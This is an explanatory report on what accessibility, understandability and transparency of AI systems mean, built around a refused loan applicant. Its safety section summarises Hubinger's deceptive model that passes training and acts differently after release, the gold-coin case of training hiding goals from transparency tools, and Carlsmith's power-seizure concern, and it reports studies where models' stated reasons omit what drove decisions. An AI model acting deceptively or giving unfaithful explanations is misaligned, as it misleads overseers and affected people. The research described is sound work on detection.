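# Accessibility and understandability of AI systems to their users

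## What does it mean to call an AI system accessible or understandable?

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice on loans, diagnoses and job applications. Most users, meaning the people who work with these systems or act on their output, have no technical training. Researchers, regulators and companies often ask that the systems be "accessible" or "understandable" to them. These words cover several demands: that a person can get information about the system, that the person understands the system correctly, and that the information is true. Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee the others.

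The difficulty is greatest with language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and it produces an answer by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that no programmer chose and that nobody can read as a set of rules.

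Information about a system is accessible to a person who can obtain it in a form they can use. The word has two other common meanings. In product design and disability law, an accessible chatbot is one that people with disabilities can operate, for instance through a screen reader. In arguments about oversight, an accessible model is one that outside researchers can inspect and test. This report uses "disability access" and "researcher access" for those two meanings, and "accessible" alone for the first.

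A system is understandable to a person if they can form a largely correct picture of what it does and why. Psychologists call this kind of picture a mental model. People use mental models to predict what things will do, as a driver expects the car to slow when they press the brake. They can also test a mental model by checking its predictions. A loan officer who thinks an AI assistant weighs only income and debt will expect it to give the same advice about two applicants who match on both, and can see whether it does.

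Truth here mostly means faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats faithfulness as a separate requirement. Its basic principle requires only that a system give some evidence or reasons, whether or not they are correct or intelligible. Two other principles require that the intended reader understand the explanation and that it correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The report also distinguishes an accurate explanation from an accurate decision. A bank's system may correctly refuse a risky loan but give a false reason, or it may make a bad decision and accurately explain how it did so.

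### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an assistant built on a language model to advise its loan officers. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority. A woman applies for a loan, the assistant advises the loan officer to refuse, the officer follows the advice, and the woman asks why.

If the developer has published the model's weights, the bank could point her to them. She could download the file and run it on rented hardware, but she would learn nothing about her loan from it.

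The bank could instead send her a friendly letter, which a language model can write in seconds. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces one that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to explain a prediction by a separate machine-learning model. The letter puts the applicant's credit risk at 70%, against a limit of 25% for approval. It gives the loan's 48-month term as the main reason, compared with an average of around 18 months for approved applicants, followed by a low checking-account balance. It ends by advising the applicant to ask for a shorter loan. Such a letter is easy to follow, but it gives the reader no way to check whether the length of the loan really drove the refusal. If it did not, she still does not understand the system.

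Or perhaps an engineer at the bank has studied the case by varying each input and measuring how the advice changed, and has written up the results in sixty pages of statistics. The report is accurate, but it is kept in the bank's internal files, and the applicant couldn't understand it even if she had a copy.

There is some tradeoff between how accurate an explanation is and how easy it is to understand. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes the same finding to a colleague, an undergraduate and her parents, with less detail each time. Leaving out detail is different from giving the wrong reason, but the applicant cannot tell from the letter which has happened.

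A customer in Austria ran into most of these problems at once, as described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that she could not work out from this how the firm had arrived at the score. A Vienna court, which later had to enforce that ruling, saw clear signs that the information was also false, because it showed her with very good credit standing while the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

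The Vienna court's expert thought the customer should receive the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, her own value on each factor, and the ranges of data that earn the same value. The firm should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. This information would do much to establish the truth, but few customers could understand it. The Court of Justice wanted an explanation that was both true and understandable. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

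### Where readable reasons come from

A language model can supply the reasons for a letter like the bank's in two ways. Many models write out steps before they answer, and this reasoning text (also called chain of thought) may already contain a justification. Someone can also ask the same model, or a different one, to justify the answer afterward. In both cases the model generates the explanation much as it generates any other text, and the explanation is not a log of the computation behind the answer.

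Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested how much a model's stated reasoning can leave out. They had seven models act as loan officers and decide on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model proposed attributes that might affect the decision and wrote paired versions of each application, one that emphasized the attribute and one that removed or reversed it. The researchers then counted the pairs in which the decision flipped, tested whether the flips favored one direction, and checked whether the models cited the attribute as a reason in their reasoning text.

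When a sentence about religious affiliation was changed, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, so an applicant whose result depended on that sentence would usually not have learned this from the stated reasons. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when refusing and as outweighed by creditworthiness when approving. Either explanation would satisfy a careful reader who saw it alone. The effect is small, so religion changed nothing for most applicants, and machine-written variations can differ in unintended ways (a quality check rejected 42% of the candidate attributes).

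A model's stated reason for a choice is sometimes the real one. When a model gives a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option, *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) checks that reason by supplying the fact and asking again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rejected *The Hole in the Wall* and gave as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. When the fact was added, the model switched to that option. Because adding any sentence to a profile might make the model choose it, the experiment also adds the same sentence to a profile that the model had never mentioned.

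Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a broader test. A faithful explanation, they argue, should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed an observer a model's answer to one question, say whether a certain patient has heart disease, and asked what the model would answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects. The observer guessed once without the model's explanation and once with it. Their score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible:

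(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 84%, the score is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ran from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. So the explanations do contain information about how the model decides, but between 5% and 15% of them led every observer to the wrong prediction. The observers were also language models, so the result shows what a reader could learn from the explanations, but not what human readers do learn. This is limited comfort to the loan applicant, who can't tell from an average over thousands of explanations whether her own letter is misleading.

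### What there is to understand

The applicant wants the reason for one output. Someone else at the bank may want to understand something quite different about the same assistant.

An engineer may care about the internal computation: which patterns of activity inside the network lead from the application to the advice. Interpretability is the study of how a model works inside, while explainability is a system's capacity to give human-readable reasons for its outputs. Usage is loose, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats the two words as names for one field. (Transparency, the umbrella term over both, has rival definitions of its own.)

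The loan officer, who sees hundreds of applications, has more use for understanding the assistant's general behaviour and limits, including what it tends to weigh, where it goes wrong, and which cases it was never built for. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that is shown a picture of an apple, and they want such a system to flag that it has no sensible answer. If the assistant is an agent, meaning that it takes actions over several steps and does not just reply, understanding it also includes knowing what it did, such as whether it pulled a credit file, wrote to an employer, or skipped a check. It also includes understanding the choices people made. In the letter about the 48-month loan, the 25% limit decides the outcome as much as the 70% estimate does, and studying the model would not reveal why someone set the limit there.

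In *Interpretability requirements*, a guide from a safety programme at the University of York, Ward sorts these needs by role. Developers mostly need to understand the logic of the whole model, so that they can predict and correct bad behaviour, while end-users need explanations of individual decisions. That seems right for the applicant but less so for the loan officer, who must decide every day how far to rely on the assistant and may never learn how it works overall from explanations of single decisions.

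### Who understands what, by what means, and for what purpose

Calling an AI system "accessible" or "understandable" is therefore incomplete until one adds to whom. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare earlier definitions and arrive at a similar structure. They define an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand a given matter, in a context and with a goal. They list context separately but allow that the goal may belong to it, so the four main parts are the person, the thing to understand, the means and the purpose.

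Changing any of them can change whether a system counts as understandable. The sixty-page report makes the refusal understandable to a statistician but not to the applicant. A letter may help her understand this refusal but not how the assistant treats other people. She might learn more from a form that let her change the loan's length and see how the advice changed, and she could use it before applying.

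Leue and colleagues build truth into the definition, so that only "provably correct" information counts as an explanation. A false letter would then not be an explanation at all, and it would make no sense to ask whether an explanation is faithful, which is what the applicant most needs to ask. The definition also suits systems that engineers build from a formal specification, against which they can prove a statement correct. A language model has no such specification of how it reaches its answers. Phillips and colleagues' separation of explanation from accuracy is therefore more useful here.

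People most easily forget to consider what an explanation is for. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and they also own a home they could live in. Either fact disqualifies them. A language model, given the rules and the application, explained that their assets were too high. This explanation is true and readable, and it cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will be refused because of the home. The problem is common where several rules apply at once. Of 17,859 explanations that gave at least one correct reason in full, 37% would have left the person refused after acting on them. Language models asked to judge whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, but a strong model spotted the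 failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows why the housing explanation can count as faithful on one test and unfaithful on another. One standard test, sufficiency, keeps only the factors in the explanation and checks whether the decision stays the same. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those factors and checks whether the decision changes. The family's explanation passes the first test because high assets alone disqualify them, but fails the second because they would be refused even without high assets. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that is only partly specified. An explanation must match the model's behaviour, but someone must decide what exactly it claims about that behaviour, based on how it will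 be used.

US lenders must send people they refuse a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved profile, dividing the difference in risk score among the factors, and naming the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The method splits the 4 points evenly between the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was an error in the applicant's file, the notice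 would give the applicant no reason to check it.

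## How do AI safety researchers differ in what they mean?

Most people who work on AI safety want AI systems to be transparent, but they mean different things by it. Some want engineers to be able to inspect a model's internals for hidden aims. Others want models simple enough for a person to work through by hand. Governance scholars tend to ask whether someone like the loan applicant could understand the system, and some researchers care most about whether its owners tell her the truth. The bank's loan assistant could meet some of these demands and fail others.

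### Looking inside the model

Among researchers who fear that advanced AI could escape human control, transparency usually means that experts can see what is going on inside a model. Evan Hubinger described three ways to achieve this in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, and Xu restates them in *Transparency Trichotomy*. In transparency via inspection, people study the trained model with special tools. In transparency via training, developers reward the model during training for being as transparent as possible. In transparency via architecture, they choose a model structure that is easier to understand. For example, a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is usually easier to follow than a neural network such as a language model.

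In these definitions, the person who understands M is a developer or researcher rather than a user, because Hubinger is worried about a problem that no user could spot. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, he calls a model deceptive if it understands how its training works and behaves well in order to get through it. Such a model could pass its developers' tests and act differently after release. More testing might not reveal this, since the model might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), also by Hubinger, includes a plan for people to use transparency tools to check a trained model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour.

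That purpose requires a very high standard of understanding. Hubinger distinguishes best-case transparency, understanding some chosen part of a model well, from worst-case transparency, being able to tell whether a given thing exists anywhere in the model. If researchers found the part of the loan assistant that compares debt with income, and could say exactly what it does, they would have best-case transparency. To be sure that the assistant never marks people down for their religion, they would need worst-case transparency, because they would have to know that no part of it does so, alone or in combination with other parts.

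Using the tools to correct a model can also make them less reliable. Hubinger imagines tools that show that a model cares about gold coins. Its developers don't want this, so they train the model until the tools no longer detect it. Either the model has stopped caring about them, or it still cares and the tools now miss it. Hubinger wants tools that are "robust to training", so that only the first can happen. When he wrote the post, he thought there had been essentially no progress towards them.

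The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "transparency tools" in a somewhat wider sense in an essay on how to give advanced AI systems safe motivations. He contrasts them with "behavioral science", which covers what people can learn by watching how an AI acts in many different circumstances. Transparency tools give some access to what produces this behavior, such as the AI's reasoning, its picture of the world and the factors that influence its decisions. Carlsmith is also concerned with a danger that developers can't safely test for, because the test would require giving an AI a real chance to seize power. The AI has to turn down such a chance the first time it gets one.

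Carlsmith describes three kinds of approach. He uses "interpretability" to mean making the model itself less opaque. A "new paradigm" would replace machine learning with something people understand from the start, as programmers understand code they wrote. "Open agency" leaves the individual models opaque but combines them into a system that people can follow, for instance by having a model reason in text. Carlsmith compares this to a corporation. Nobody can read the employees' brains, but an outsider could follow the corporation's plans from its memos if those memos faithfully reflect what drives its behaviour. He acknowledges that the reasoning text of current models often does not meet this condition.

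All three of Hubinger's routes also depend on knowing how well researchers must understand a model to rule out bad behaviour. Researchers can identify parts of a network and describe what those parts do, but judging when they understand the model well enough is much harder. A developer who wants to train a model to be understandable needs to turn that judgement into a score.

### Models that a person can work through

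In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote mainly about models that learn from labelled examples to make predictions, such as which borrowers will repay. He argued that people ask for interpretability when the goal they can write down for a model differs from what they care about. One model he discusses learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the data because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have treated patients with asthma less aggressively, and the prediction would have stopped being true. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed this problem.

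Lipton uses "interpretability" as the umbrella term and divides it into transparency and post-hoc explanations. Transparency concerns how the model works and has separate forms for the whole model, its parts and the algorithm that trained it.

A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Imagine that the bank used a paper scorecard instead of a language model. Everyone starts with 500 points, loses 40 for each late payment, gains 10 for each year of their accounts' average age, and needs 520 for approval. An applicant with one late payment and accounts that are eight years old on average gets 500 − 40 + 80 = 540, and the loan officer can check this with a pencil. (Other researchers use "simulatability" for how well a person can predict a model's outputs, which is a test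 of the person's understanding. Lipton's version describes the model.)

A simple type of model is not always simulatable. A scorecard with 50,000 lines works in the same way as a short one, but no officer could get through it. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable in themselves, and says that a very large one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the number of steps needed for one decision. A full decision tree with 20 levels of questions has more than a million endpoints, but each applicant answers only 20 questions, so the officer could easily trace one decision without grasping the whole tree.

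Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The scorecard is decomposable, since "40 points off for each late payment" makes sense on its own. Models that use anonymous or heavily processed data are excluded. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too quickly. In a model of flu risk, the number attached to vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who saw only a positive number might conclude that vaccination causes flu.

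Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on unseen data. No such guarantee exists for modern neural networks. The guarantee is useful to an engineer who has to retrain a model regularly, but it doesn't help the applicant with her refusal.

Post-hoc explanations convey something about a model without necessarily showing how it works. They include explanations in words, visualisations, and examples of similar cases. People explain themselves this way too, and Lipton notes that humans have none of his three forms of transparency. He sees value in such explanations but asks how anyone could show that one is correct and "not merely appeasing".

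Reasoning text doesn't fit easily into this division. Like a post-hoc explanation, it may not reflect the computation, but the answer may depend on it, so it can also be part of how the system works. Carlsmith counts it as a route to transparency. The question of how to classify it hardly arose when Lipton wrote his paper, and someone who follows him could reasonably put it on either side.

In Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a black box can be a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. The scorecard passes all of Lipton's tests, but the applicant can't use it if the bank refuses to show it to her. Rudin also objects to what many researchers call an explanation, a second model that imitates most of what the black box does. An imitation that matches the original in most cases can still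 give the wrong reason in the applicant's case.

### Understanding for people without training

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines transparency as the "accessibility and understandability" of a system's internal mechanisms and decision processes "to humans without technical background". It defines explainability and interpretability by what experts in the relevant field can understand. A system that gives a loan specialist clear reasons could therefore be explainable in this sense without being transparent to an applicant who has no technical background.

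Their main concern is fairness. They complain that the EU's AI Act uses the three words interchangeably and sets no measurable standard of fair treatment. They think this exposes companies to legal risk and discourages investment. They propose a public dashboard where companies would report fairness figures for their systems and explain what each figure means. Readers could also see whether an independent body had audited the report.

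The definition is in some tension with the rest of the paper. Taken literally, it requires lay people to understand a system's internal mechanisms, which even experts can't fully do for a language model. The dashboard would show how a system treats different groups but not how it works inside. Elsewhere in the paper, Teodorescu and colleagues define transparency as all the methods by which an AI conveys the meaning of its results to the user, including vague and purely qualitative ones. The bank's friendly letter would meet this second definition but fall well short of the first.

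Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, start from the confusion. They collect seven definitions of transparency from different fields:

- In public policy, it means disclosing meaningful information about consumer data in comprehensible language.
- In work on data collection, it means telling consumers, in terms they understand, how a company collects data and what its privacy policies are.
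- In work on data processing, it means a comprehensible account of how a company processes, stores and uses consumers' data.
- For reproducibility, it means disclosing what others need in order to reproduce a system's performance.
- For intelligibility, it means disclosing a system's relevant functions and limits in a way that stakeholders can comprehend.
- For interpretability, it means an explanation that helps people understand how a system functions.
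- For fairness, it means disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups.

Five of the seven mention comprehension in some form. None of them explicitly requires the information to be true, although "disclosing" something false is arguably not disclosure.

Mei and colleagues propose that transparency should be user-appropriate, user-centered and honest. Information is user-appropriate if the person can understand its content, style and level of detail. It is user-centered if it gives insight into behaviour the user has seen while using the system. It is honest if it is true and as comprehensive as necessary, and if those who build or own the system do not intend to deceive. The aim is to let people decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions deserve trust.

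Honesty in this sense covers more than faithfulness. A bank could send the applicant an accurate account of every setting of its model, knowing that she will give up after the first page and assume the bank is right because it was so thorough. Mei and colleagues call this information overload and list it with deception among the ways of harming transparency. Lipton, who asked in 2016 what makes a model interpretable, co-wrote this 2023 account of what its users need to know, so the two accounts don't come from rival schools.

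In 2026 an international group of researchers, companies and government institutes included "legibility" among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They define it as the capacity to present an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users and outsiders affected by its actions. They distinguish it from auditability, which is whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did. A complete log makes an agent auditable even if only an engineer can read it. The definition of legibility does not itself require the account to be faithful, though the group recognises that reasoning text sometimes isn't.

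### How unsettled the words are

Specialists disagree about whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience in explaining language-processing systems, ten from industry and five from universities. Ten said that interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, and ten said that explainability refers to explaining a model's output, whatever happens inside. Yet seven thought the two words were interchangeable, so at least two of them must also have defined interpretability as understanding the model itself. The interviewees from industry used the terms more consistently than the academics did. The sample is small, and most of the 94 experts contacted did not take part, so the exact proportions don't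 mean much.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles on user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors carefully separate interpretability from explainability, while others treat the difference as secondary, often because of intuitions from their own discipline.

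Many researchers don't formally define their goal. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The model's classifications matched the team's own in 88% of 25 spot checks, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain.

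Researchers can also classify the same work differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models whose logic is explicit by design and simple enough for people to follow, and they classify the study of a neural network's internal computations as post-hoc explainability. Hubinger would call that study transparency via inspection. Lipton contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanations, although he admits the line between them is not absolute.

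Even researchers who cite the same source sometimes define transparency differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton for algorithmic transparency but describes it as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. Lipton applied the term to the algorithm that trains the model. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, follows Lipton in using the term for guarantees that the learning algorithm provides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also cites Lipton when it treats transparency as a matter of systems and governance, though his three forms of transparency all concern the model and its training.

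Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, got Lipton's scheme the wrong way round by putting explainability at the top, with transparency and interpretability below it. They later added one footnote to say that Lipton's umbrella term is interpretability, and another to say that a definition of explainability they had taken from a different paper actually defined interpretability. Anyone who had learned the terms from the original chapter would have misread Lipton.

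*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, argues that some of the field's defenders use the ambiguity of its terms to stay flexible when critics challenge them. Its own glossary treats opacity as relative to the person, but defines interpretable AI as a model that developers and experts in the subject can directly understand. By that definition, a system could be fully interpretable and still be incomprehensible to most of its users.

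### The usages compared

The table lists what each usage requires. The last column distinguishes properties, which a system has regardless of who looks at it, from relations, which hold between a system and particular people.

| Usage | Who understands? | What do they understand? | Must it be true? | Property or relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* | Developers and researchers | The model's inner workings, including anything hidden | Yes | Relation to experts and their tools |
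| Transparency tools in Carlsmith | People who train and oversee the AI | Its reasoning and motivations | Yes | Relation to overseers |
| Transparency in Lipton | A person able to follow the mathematics | The whole model, its parts or its training | Yes, since the person studies the model itself | Mostly a property |
| Post-hoc explanations in Lipton | Practitioners and users | Often a single output | Not guaranteed | Relation to the reader |
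| Transparency in Teodorescu and colleagues | People without technical background | Internal mechanisms and decision processes | Not stated | Relation to lay people |
| Transparency in Mei and colleagues | Users and other stakeholders | The behaviour they have seen, and whether to trust it | Yes | Relation to each user |
| Legibility of agents | Deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders | Plans, tools and steps | Not stated | Relation to several audiences |

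Lipton's transparency comes closest to being a property of the model, because a model's size and structure are the same for everyone. The person still matters a little, since what counts as "reasonable time" depends on who is doing the calculation. Lipton thinks this leaves only limited room for disagreement, because human abilities are limited. Nobody can work through billions of numbers by hand, so no language model is simulatable for anyone. The audience matters much more for the other usages.

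### The refused loan again

Suppose the company behind the bank's assistant has studied the model with the best available tools and found no sign of hidden aims. This finding provides some of the reassurance Hubinger wants, though it is far from worst-case transparency. It doesn't explain to the applicant why the bank refused her. It may not help the bank much either, since a model without hidden aims can still make poor credit decisions.

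The assistant is far too large to meet Lipton's standard of simulatability. It also lacks decomposability, because most of its numbers have no intuitive meaning, and algorithmic transparency, because nobody can prove in advance what its training will produce. The letter that gives the loan's 48-month term as the main reason is a post-hoc explanation.

The applicant can read the letter easily, and it concerns her own case, so it is user-appropriate and user-centered. It is honest only if the length of the loan contributed to the refusal. She has reason to doubt that it did, because Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its decision. If the bank's staff believe a false letter, they don't intend to deceive her, but the letter still fails because it isn't true.

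The assistant might also keep a readable record showing that it opened her credit file, compared her income with her debts and drafted the refusal. This would make the assistant much more legible as an agent. She could notice from the record if it had opened the wrong person's file, but she could tell how much weight it gave to each fact only if the record faithfully covered that too.

The paper scorecard gets almost the opposite results. It has all three of Lipton's forms of transparency if the bank derived the points with a well-understood method. Hubinger's worry hardly arises, because three lines of arithmetic can't contain a secret plan. But if the bank keeps the scorecard to itself and sends the applicant a form letter, she learns less than she would from an honest letter about the assistant. If the bank gives her the scorecard, most of the problem disappears, because she can work out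 her score and see how a year without late payments would improve it.

### Different words or different fears?

Some of this disagreement is only about words. One can test this by asking each side to say what it means without using the word "transparent". Hubinger could then say that experts have checked the assistant for deception, and Teodorescu and colleagues could say that lay people can't follow how it decides. Both statements can be true, so the two sides would not disagree. Disagreement over whether a decision tree is "interpretable" also ends once everyone knows whether the question is about its type, its size or the person reading it.

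Much of the disagreement remains after the terms are clarified, because the researchers fear different things. Hubinger and Carlsmith fear a model that hides its aims until it is too late to correct them. An honest letter to every loan applicant would do little to prevent that, because the bank's assistant could give true reasons for every decision and still behave differently if someone gave it access to the bank's payment system.

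Teodorescu and colleagues fear unfair decisions, which neither a clean inspection for deception nor a truthful letter would necessarily reveal. One of the standards they list, equalized opportunity, requires the same true positive rate in every group:

true positive rate = good borrowers approved ÷ (good borrowers approved + good borrowers refused)

If two groups each have 100 applicants who would repay their loans, and the assistant approves 80 in the first group and 60 in the second, its approval rates of 80% and 60% fail the standard. Each of the 40 applicants it refused in the second group might still receive a true reason, such as a short credit history. But none of them could discover the pattern from their own letter, because seeing it requires comparing the groups.

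*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) addresses a related fear, that people will be unable to challenge a decision that wrongs them. It argues that most explanation methods of the time were at best reliable for cases close to the one they explained, and were misleading about the model as a whole. For example, a loan applicant who asked for 48 months might correctly learn that a shorter loan would have changed her result, but wrongly conclude that the bank refuses everyone who asks for 48 months. The paper recommends interactive explanations that make it easier to contest a decision, which a dashboard of group averages would not give her.

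Mei and colleagues fear misplaced trust. They point out that the deployer usually chooses the explanation and may want to lead users into some action, while the users want to find out whether the system deserves their trust. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 58.8% said they used explanations to enhance trust, and 23.5% had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. For respondents who use explanations to enhance trust, an explanation that raises trust has succeeded, but it may be doing harm if nobody has checked that it is faithful.

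The fears partly overlap. Lipton mentions trust, fairness and the right to contest a decision among the reasons people give for wanting interpretability, and an undetected deceptive model would be an extreme case of misplaced trust. But the fear someone took most seriously would affect how they spent a limited budget. Hubinger would presumably fund better tools for studying neural networks, Teodorescu and colleagues would fund audits of how systems treat different groups, and Mei and colleagues would want to know whether users can tell a sound system from an unsound one. Better definitions won't settle these disagreements, because they are about priorities.

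Researchers also disagree about what is possible. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI systems will think in concepts that humans can't grasp. If they do, such systems may be unable to meet the first definition from Teodorescu and colleagues, however much effort goes into explaining them. A user might still get an honest answer about what would have changed a particular decision, which is closer to what Mei and colleagues ask for.

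Improving one kind of transparency can also make another worse. If developers train the assistant to write explanations that applicants find clear and satisfying, it may learn to produce such explanations whether or not they are true. This resembles the gold-coin problem, with the applicant in place of the tools. A bank that publishes its scorecard also makes the scorecard easier to game. Lipton describes how borrowers improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their score without making them more likely to repay the loan.

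## Does transparency require that users understand the system, or only that experts do?

Whether transparency requires that users understand a system, or only that experts do, depends on what people need the understanding for. A bank with a limited budget, for example, may have to choose between paying specialists to study its loan assistant and helping applicants understand it.

### The argument for experts

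Someone who thinks that expert understanding is enough could argue as follows:

1. The gravest danger from an AI system is that it deceives people about what it is doing or aiming at.
2. Users can't detect such deception from the system's output.
3. Experts may be able to, because they can examine the model's internals and run far more tests than any user.
4. People reasonably rely on medicines and aircraft that they don't understand, because qualified bodies check them.
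5. Therefore, transparency requires that experts understand the system, and users need to know only that experts have checked it.

The second premise is hard to deny. A deceptive assistant could write the same letters as an honest one, so the refused applicant couldn't tell which kind she was dealing with, however many letters she read. She couldn't detect much milder faults either. Arcuschin and colleagues had to compare many paired applications to find that religion affected loan decisions, and an applicant sees only one decision.

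But it doesn't follow that only experts need to understand an AI system. Users might need some understanding of it even if they could never detect its worst fault. A driver has to rely on a mechanic to find a hairline crack in a brake disc, but still needs to know that the car takes longer to stop in the rain.

### The argument for users

The opposing argument starts from what users have to do:

1. Only users see the system in their own circumstances.
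2. They have to decide, case by case, when to rely on it.
3. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs the reasons for it.
4. If only a few people understand a system, everyone else depends on them, and power shifts to those few.
5. Therefore, a system that only experts understand is not transparent to the people it affects.

A loan officer may know that a local factory pays most of its wages as a December bonus, so a bank statement from March makes its workers look poorer than they are. An outside tester is unlikely to think of that. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give some support to the idea that testing a system can require such local knowledge. They argue that methods for studying a model's internals are too fragile on their own, and that researchers should combine them with severe tests of behaviour across different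 contexts. Their argument concerns researchers rather than loan officers, but researchers would need someone to tell them about details like the factory's bonus.

On the second premise, a certificate stating that the assistant is right 95% of the time doesn't help the officer find the other 5%. What would help is knowing the assistant's limits. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, give the example of a loan system that may be suitable only for applicants with a salary. An officer who knows this can set aside its advice about a self-employed plumber, without knowing anything about how the model works inside. (An officer who has to approve every small step may also stop paying attention, which is a particular problem with AI agents.)

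The third premise has official backing. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for information that lets people harmed by an AI system's output challenge it, and some laws give people a right to an explanation. But false reasons are of little use for challenging a decision, and the applicant usually can't check the reasons herself, so experts are needed to check them.

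The fourth premise is about power. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) says that transparency can help correct imbalances of information and power between technical people and everyone else. The imbalance is especially large for frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, because developers control access to the models and employ many of the people who study them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every frontier lab had a team trying to work out what its own AI was doing, and that, under very light federal regulation, the companies decided when to report worrying behaviour.

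A defender of the expert position could reply that the experts should answer to the public, as drug regulators do. This would limit the companies' power, but users would still depend on someone else's understanding unless AI systems can learn to teach them, as Been Kim and colleagues have proposed.

### What makes it reasonable to trust a medicine?

The comparison with medicines doesn't quite support the argument that only experts need to understand a system, though the argument relies heavily on it. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials and long experience had shown what it did to patients. So people can reasonably trust a medicine that even experts don't understand, provided experts have tested it well. Aircraft are a better example of expert understanding, since engineers can explain why a wing holds.

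Independent testing is one condition that makes this trust reasonable. Drug companies usually run their own trials, but a regulator with no stake in the sales sets the rules, examines the results and can refuse approval. AI companies have had more freedom. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by independent experts, reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. These frameworks describe tests that the developers plan to run themselves. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test some models, but the institute has no power to keep a model off the market.

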